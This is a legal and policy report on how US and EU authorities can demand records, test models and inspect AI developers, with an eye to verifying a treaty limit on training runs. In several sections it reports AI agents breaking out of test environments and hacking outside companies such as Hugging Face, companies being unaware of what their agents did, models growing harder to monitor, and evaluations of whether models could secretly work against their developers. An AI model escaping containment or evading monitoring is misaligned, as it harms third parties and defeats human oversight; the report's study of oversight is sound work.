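OpenAI's concern for its users was reasonable, because they were not parties to the case and most did not know that their conversations were in the sample. Removing names and addresses also protects people less in free text than in a table of figures, as the AOL case showed. But Wang was right not to let OpenAI decide which conversations were relevant. An inspectorate should insist on the same rule, because a developer that selects its own job records can leave out a forbidden run.

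The case is weaker authority for letting a government read conversations. The plaintiffs were private companies, so the Fourth Amendment did not limit them as it would limit government inspectors. They also needed the text of the conversations because they were looking for copied articles.

### Sorting ten log fields

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP, and a developer declares a run of 6 × 10^24. The logs contain the ten fields below. (The example is invented.)

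| Field | Does it identify a person? | What inspectors should get |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and number | No | Exact figures |
| Start and end times | Rarely | Exact times |
| Operations performed | No | Total for each job |
| Data sent between chips | No, if the log gives only the amount | Hourly totals |
| Customer company and its parent | Usually not | Names |
| Engineer's name and email | Yes | A code |
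| IP address | Often | The country |
| Payment details | Sometimes | A note of any customers who share a payer |
| Prompts and answers | Often | Number of tokens per day |
| Training text | Often | Number of tokens, and a hash |

The first five fields are enough to estimate the size of the run. If the developer used 6,000 H100 chips for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed, the run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the declaration. The traffic between chips helps inspectors tell whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions, because chips training one large model exchange data constantly. Company names and the note on shared payers help inspectors spot a run that a developer could have split among several subsidiaries.

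The token counts provide a second check. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in the model, so a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the chip records suggest. The hash lets inspectors confirm later that the developer has not replaced the training text. The daily count of tokens in prompts and answers shows whether there was enough customer use to occupy the chips said to be serving customers.

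Lu notes that the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required cloud providers to report a foreign customer's name, address, payment source, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. These details suited a rule about cyberattacks, but most of them would not help anyone measure a training run.

If the figures did not match, inspectors could ask the company to identify an engineer listed only by a code and arrange an interview. They should need a judge's approval to read any training text, and the judge should ask why a token count was not enough. Users' conversations should stay closed even then, because reading them would not show why 3,000 chips ran an undeclared job for a month.

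## What US authorities obtain from AI companies, 2023 to 2026

American officials have tested unreleased AI models and demanded developers' internal records, almost always without entering a company's buildings. Some of this access comes from voluntary agreements with the companies, and the rest comes from laws that Congress and the states wrote mostly for other purposes, such as securing defense supplies and combating consumer fraud.

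### The Defense Production Act

In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law passed in 1950 to help the President mobilize industry, to collect information about AI. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The companies had to describe how they protected the training run and the model weights, and share their safety test results. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report its size and location.

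The department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted the rule.

Critics said that Biden had stretched a law about production to cover regulation. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. But the reporting duty had a reasonable basis in the Act's text. Section 705 lets the President collect information needed to carry out the Act. Officials may also take sworn testimony and inspect "the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

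Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing in federal law to a general power to inspect a data center, but it would be a weak basis for treaty inspections. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inspection and make sure that no other agency already has the information. The inspection must also serve the Act, which is mainly meant to increase production for national defense, whereas an AI treaty would require companies to train less. Section 705 also restricts the disclosure of confidential information, so officials could not freely share it with foreign inspectors. A company that refused entry would cite *Barlow's*, in which the Supreme Court required a warrant even though the statute seemed to allow entry without one.

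Section 705 may not be in force. Like most of the Defense Production Act, it expires unless Congress renews it. These provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended them to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). In June 2026, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed extending the Act to 2031.

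Congress appears to have renewed the Defense Production Act in some form. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described new spending in October, although agencies can often spend money after a program has lapsed. Stronger evidence is a survey of about 500 manufacturers that the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced on November 16, which Newsroom America categorized under the Act. Commerce usually relies on section 705 to make companies answer such surveys. Neither report proves that this power survived September.

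### Testing by agreement

The government gets its deepest access through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding under which the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would receive major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a White House order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

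Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see capabilities that the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

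That is better access than an agency could normally get with a subpoena. An agency can demand a company's own test results but would have trouble forcing engineers to build a special version of a model and help outsiders run it.

NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a worrying test result may still release the model. Testers also depend on the developer to tell them that a model exists. Nothing in the public description of the agreements would reveal a model that a developer trained for internal use and never mentioned.

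Either side appears able to leave easily. NIST's announcement mentions no notice period or penalty for withdrawing, and a memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent that either party can abandon. OpenAI and Anthropic have already renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article also noted that the center had no permanent legal standing because Congress had passed no law establishing it. A Commerce Secretary who lost interest could therefore close it or give it other work.

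The administration pushed out one of the center's directors, Collin Burns, four days after he started. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, which was in a dispute with the government. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. A company with reason to fear the White House might hesitate to give the center its most capable model.

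Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release by agreement with the developers. The Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing new models with the institute, but had reversed that decision by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. A foreign inspectorate that relied on the companies' goodwill could lose its access in the same way, without any change in the law.

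### The June order and the September Accord

In May 2026 the administration was considering mandatory review of models before release. It planned an executive order on AI and cybersecurity but withdrew it after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, made early access voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

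The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, asks for more but is no more binding. It is one page long. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The Accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they were not supposed to enter.
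2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure that management acts on them.

The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three dominant cloud providers, did not sign.

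Mondaq notes that the Accord has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Each company picks and pays its own auditor, and the Accord sets no standard for the auditor's qualifications or independence. Nobody has to publish the audit or send it to the government. The Accord does acknowledge that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development.

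The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce these promises anyway. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. By the same reasoning, a developer that told the public it had an independent auditor but never hired one would have misled its customers.

In 2011 the FTC accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched its social network Buzz. Google settled and agreed to outside privacy audits every two years for 20 years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million because the FTC said it had violated that settlement. A similar settlement with an AI developer could turn the Accord's third commitment into a binding order, with fines for violations.

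However, the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of the Accord. Some of the commitments are also too vague to enforce. A court can tell whether a board committee exists, but it would struggle to decide whether a company's controls are "robust". The FTC also usually can't fine a company until its second deceptive statement. The threat of FTC action is useful against a company that ignores the Accord completely, but it would do little against one that hires a friendly auditor.

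### What the FTC can demand

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency also planned to question top executives and to send demands to other companies later.

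The FTC can demand information from a company without proof of a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may do so just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. This standard is much easier to meet than probable cause and would suit routine checks of training records.

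A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand and, if that fails, can make the agency go to court to enforce it. This process gives companies the precompliance review that *Patel* requires, but it can take months.

The FTC cannot use a civil investigative demand to enter a building. The original FTC Act of 1914 gave the agency "access" to the documents of companies under investigation, and in the 1920s the FTC tried to use this power to read all the letters and telegrams of two tobacco companies. The Supreme Court refused to allow it in 1924, and Justice Holmes objected to "fishing expeditions into private papers". In consumer protection cases, the FTC must now use civil investigative demands instead.

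The FTC can also demand information from cloud providers. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the agency sent compulsory orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. The FTC issued them under its power to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. For a training run in a rented data hall, the FTC could therefore ask the developer for its logs and the cloud provider for its job records, but it could not count the chips itself. Its questions would also need some connection to consumers or competition.

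The FTC also could not easily give the records to a treaty body. A 2006 law lets it share what it collects with foreign law enforcement agencies, including some multinational ones, but mainly for cases about fraud and similar practices, which would not include violations of a limit on training.

### State subpoenas and state AI laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. The subpoena is part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. Like the FTC, Bonta can demand documents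 and testimony but must go to court if a company refuses.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This would be a remarkable order for a state court to make before a trial, and OpenAI would surely appeal.

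Several states have also passed laws about frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last duty matters most for a treaty because it covers models the public never sees. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

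New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm also reports that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. That process could fill one of the Accord's gaps by giving the state some say over who counts as an auditor.

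None of these laws appears to give state officials a right to enter a developer's offices or a data center. An auditor will need some access to do the job, but that access normally comes from its contract with the company.

| Source of access | What it can compel | Does it allow entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, if still in force | Reports, records, sworn testimony | Yes, but probably only with a warrant if the company refuses |
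| CAISSI testing agreements | Nothing; the company supplies models by choice | Only by agreement |
| June 2026 order | Nothing | No |
| White House Accord | Nothing | No |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers, testimony | No |
| California subpoena | Documents, testimony | No |
| California and New York AI laws | Published safety plans, incident reports | No |
| Illinois AI law | Safety audits | Probably only for the auditor |

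### Congress after the November elections

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would replace voluntary access with legal duties. The most intrusive, S.5061, would make developers give model weights to the National Security Agency before release. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

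The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) probably has the best prospects. Like the Accord, it includes internal risk management and independent evaluation, but it would make them law. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override state AI laws only where they are weaker.

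None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress will be friendlier to them. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has resisted binding rules, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law on audits and incident reports might attract that many. A law that let officials enter data centers seems much less likely before 2029.

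Congressional committees can demand information without a new law. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena documents and witnesses, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that the demands will involve a large amount of paperwork. A company can rarely get a court to block such a subpoena in advance. But committees exist mainly to hold hearings and write laws, so they are poorly placed to check a company's training runs every few months. States may also do more, because Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio, and each office can issue its own subpoenas.

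### Is access better by agreement or by law?

Voluntary testing has been faster than compulsory demands and has gone deeper. CAISI's testers can examine a model before its release, with its safeguards removed and the developer's engineers available to help. The FTC's demands arrived about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and they will mostly produce documents about past events, all reviewed by lawyers before they are handed over. A regulator that relied only on subpoenas would therefore know very little about models nearing release.

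However, an agreement works least well with companies that want to hide dangerous results, which are the ones that most need checking. Such a company could send the testers a weaker version of the model, or send nothing and say the model was not ready. Comparing hashes could show that the company had later released a different model from the one tested, but not that it had kept a model to itself. Embedded evaluators might notice a hidden model, but the company could ask them to leave.

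The Cato Institute objects that "voluntary" access may not be voluntary. It says the administration imposed export controls on a leading frontier developer in 2026 with little justification. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, then said the government would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". Cato calls this *jawboning*, the use of threats to get what officials have no legal power to order. No statute defines cooperation, and no agency has published the standard a company must meet. Cato fears that a president could use the same threats to punish a developer whose chatbot he considered "too woke".

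Companies can challenge such pressure in court, although Cato concludes that they cannot. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian". Cato's conclusion is more accurate for export controls, which are largely exempt from judicial review.

Pressure of this kind could also undermine the legal basis of an inspection. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court held that consent to a search is valid only if it is voluntary, not coerced. If a developer let inspectors in because an official had threatened to block its exports, and they found evidence of a crime, the developer could argue that its consent was not voluntary. The argument might fail for a large company that had negotiated with its lawyers present, but a clear statute would avoid the question.

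A company that expects the FTC to compel it to hand over its test reports has a reason to write fewer of them. Companies might also be less willing to take part in voluntary testing if CAISI passed its findings to prosecutors.

Congress could combine legal requirements with negotiated agreements and keep most of the benefits of both. It could require developers to tell CAISSI about every model above a set size, including those for internal use, and to submit each one for testing a fixed number of days before using or releasing it. It could also establish the center by statute and protect its director from dismissal without cause, although the courts might not uphold that protection. Negotiated agreements could still cover detailed work, such as building versions of a model without safeguards, because that work depends on engineers who are willing to help. The law should also forbid using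 the center's results to punish a company for anything except lying to the testers or breaking the testing rules. Developers would then have less reason to hide a bad result and would risk punishment if they did.

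## The EU AI Office's powers over AI models, 2024 to 2026

European Union officials can already demand an AI developer's source code and model weights. The AI Act sets duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

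Developers must generally keep technical documentation on each model, including the computing power used to train it and its energy consumption, which a treaty inspector would also want to know. Models with *systemic risk* could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. Their developers must also test the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

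### From a request to a fine

The AI Office normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq.

If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The text does not require suspicion of a violation for this second kind of evaluation. The Office could apparently test each leading model in turn, as treaty inspectors make routine visits, as long as it consulted the AI Board, which represents the member states.

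Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, ignores a request for information, withholds access to a model or disregards a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

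The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

### What an access decision may demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let outside software send questions to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10. A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access may include:

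- APIs
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model

CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported that the March 2026 draft covered access to APIs, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final text kept these items in a non-exhaustive list. Officials may also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. If those employees use a version of the model without safeguards, the Commission could presumably demand it too, whereas American testers get such versions only when developers agree.

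The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds for the connection. The Regulation also lets the Commission make the developer switch off logs of what officials do with the model, but only as far as the evaluation requires. From those logs, the developer could read the test questions and train the model to pass. But switching them off would also make it harder for the developer to notice a thief using an official's account, so the Commission would be wise to keep its own log.

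A developer might go to court to challenge a demand for weights. The Commission may use an implementing regulation to fill in the details of a law but not to extend it, and Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission would reply that weights fall under "further appropriate technical means". That is probably right if officials test the weights on the developer's own machines. A demand for a copy would be harder to justify, because the Regulation provides only for "access" and a copy could be stolen.

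The list has a more serious gap for a treaty that limits training. It covers the infrastructure that *hosts* a model, which may not be in the data center where the model was trained. Article 91 lets the Office ask how much computing power the developer used, but nothing in the Regulation expressly lets officials check the answer against the training cluster's own records. In a November 2026 open letter, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about computing power.

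### Experts, secrets and the right to reply

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose them through an open call, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and must check at least the previous 12 months for contracts between the two. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can dismiss one who loses their independence or fails to protect secrets.

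Experts must promise confidentiality and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The European Commission must also protect business secrets in its files, but it can disclose them if the need for disclosure outweighs the harm it would cause. For example, another developer accused of a violation may need to see them to defend itself. Normally only that developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full documents, and they may not share them with their client.

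Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can see the file only after receiving these findings, and has at least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft, to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

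These rights apply to fines, but the Regulation gives a developer no hearing before it must open its model to officials. As in a dawn raid, the developer must normally comply first and challenge the decision in court afterwards.

### Can officials enter the building?

The AI Office can enter business premises to inspect certain AI *systems*, but not to check whether a developer has met its duties for a *model*. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

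The power comes from Article 75a, which the EU added to the Act in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers AI systems that come from the same company or group as their underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

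Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares these powers to those in competition law. The rules on police help and a judge's approval are much the same as those for a dawn raid.

Article 75a authorizes inspections for tasks "under this Section", meaning the Act's section on AI systems. The powers over AI models are in a different section, which has no equivalent provision. The table compares the two sections.

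| Power | Over models | Over the AI systems covered by Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes | Yes |
| Demand access for testing | Yes, including weights | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

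Officials could still inspect the offices of a company that develops both a model and a product built on it. If they entered OpenAI's European offices to investigate ChatGPT, they might find evidence about the underlying model. Article 75a lets the Office use what it collects only for the purpose of the AI Act, which includes the Act's rules on models. Under the *Deutsche Bahn* ruling, however, officials could probably open a new case over such evidence only if they had found it by chance.

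Even then, officials would have difficulty getting into the rented hall in Frankfurt. They may enter only the premises of the "operator concerned", a term that covers companies such as the system's developer, importer or distributor. A cloud provider does not become an operator just by renting out chips, so the Office would have to persuade a court that the hall counted as the developer's premises. Most frontier training takes place outside the EU, where Article 75a gives no right of entry.

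### The first requests

Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission did not yet have enforcement powers, but The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that it was in talks with both companies by July 31.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and the law firm on Mondaq dates them to August 29. The later date must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26.

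In some of its requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

The same sources disagree about whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Euractiv describes a similar procedure for models, in which a developer that ignores a first request receives a second and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

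Article 101, as adopted in 2024, makes no such distinction and allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. The Commission therefore seems to have chosen to start with a milder step and keep a stronger one available. It has not needed the stronger one so far. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that all the companies had replied.

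The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents. It sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On November 6 the Office sent the two companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk notes that the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

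Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If she is right, written questions will not be enough and officials would have to examine the agents' logs themselves, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. By the start of December the Commission had announced no fine and no evaluation of either company's models under Article 92.

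### Does the Act cover a model still under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say that this exclusion leaves Europeans "unprotected". Constantin reports that lawyers also read the exclusion as covering testing.

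European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the EU's AI Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

The exclusion contains no exception for loss of control, so Regnier's statement goes further than the text. A better argument for the Commission is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Another is that the exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so a company that tests a model it already sells cannot rely on it.

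A third, weaker argument is that an agent's attack on a real company counts as testing "in real world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover. It is weaker because the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these attacks.

The Commission's claim to authority is weakest over a model that the developer never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it only for its own research and argue that the Act did not apply. China's rules on generative AI have a similar gap, but California's SB 53 covers models that companies use internally.

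No court has settled the question. Even if Regnier's reading prevails, it will be of little help to treaty inspectors, who need to check a training run before anything has gone wrong.

### If an American developer refuses

A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, and under Article 92 the Commission can send its demands to the developer or the representative. But a representative may be a small outside firm that holds the paperwork and cannot log in to the model.

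If the developer refused access, the Commission could fine it. The maximum fine for a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission could collect from the company's assets in Europe but would struggle to do so in the United States, where courts traditionally do not enforce foreign fines. The Regulation's provisions on time limits mention periodic penalty payments, but Article 101 as adopted provides only for fines. A rich developer might therefore pay the fine and continue to withhold its weights, at least until the Commission imposed another.

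The threat to bar a model from the EU market is more powerful. The developer could lose its European customers, and those customers would lose a product they may depend on. But the threat has little effect on a company that does not sell the model in Europe.

The US government can also block access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test Anthropic's Mythos model only after months of negotiation because American export controls had restricted the model's release abroad, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Commission could hardly call a developer negligent for obeying its own government, so a court might overturn a fine.

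Staffing and politics may also limit the Office. The New Indian Express reports that the Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers too few, and that earlier EU action against technology companies angered Washington.

### Sharing findings with a treaty body

No treaty body exists to receive the Office's findings. In autumn 2026 the United States declined to join a French plan for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). On December 1, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

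If such a body were created, the Office could send it conclusions that contained no secrets, such as that a model had failed a safety test. It would have much less freedom to send the evidence. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU, but an international inspectorate is not the regulator of any country. Article 75a's limit on use would be a further obstacle to sharing evidence from inspections of AI systems, because checking compliance with a treaty is not a purpose of the AI Act.

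A treaty could solve both problems if the EU itself joined, because the EU's international agreements take priority over its ordinary legislation. The EU should still amend the two articles to say which records the Office may pass on. An American developer would be more willing to let the Office test its weights if the law allowed the inspectorate to receive the training run's FLOP count and the test results, but never the weights.

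## Inspectors stationed inside companies, and the AI evaluators of 2026

The EU's AI Office has mostly learned about developers by writing to them, while an inspector stationed at a company can read its files and question its engineers every day. The United States has stationed inspectors in private slaughterhouses since 1906, and later did the same at nuclear plants and large banks. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators similar access, but no law requires them to do so.

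### What the companies promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his pledge on September 12. Ough quotes it as allowing evaluators to publish findings about "the access they received or didn't receive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer, and each developer to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

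The first evaluator Anthropic named, the consultancy Accenture, did not fit those terms. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient with a developer if its parent company also earns money from that developer in other ways.

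Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on October 5, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control over publication. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

### Who was inside by December 2026

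Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, comes closest to the original promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

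Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, the biosecurity group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced a more limited program on November 16, with four organizations:

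| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training |
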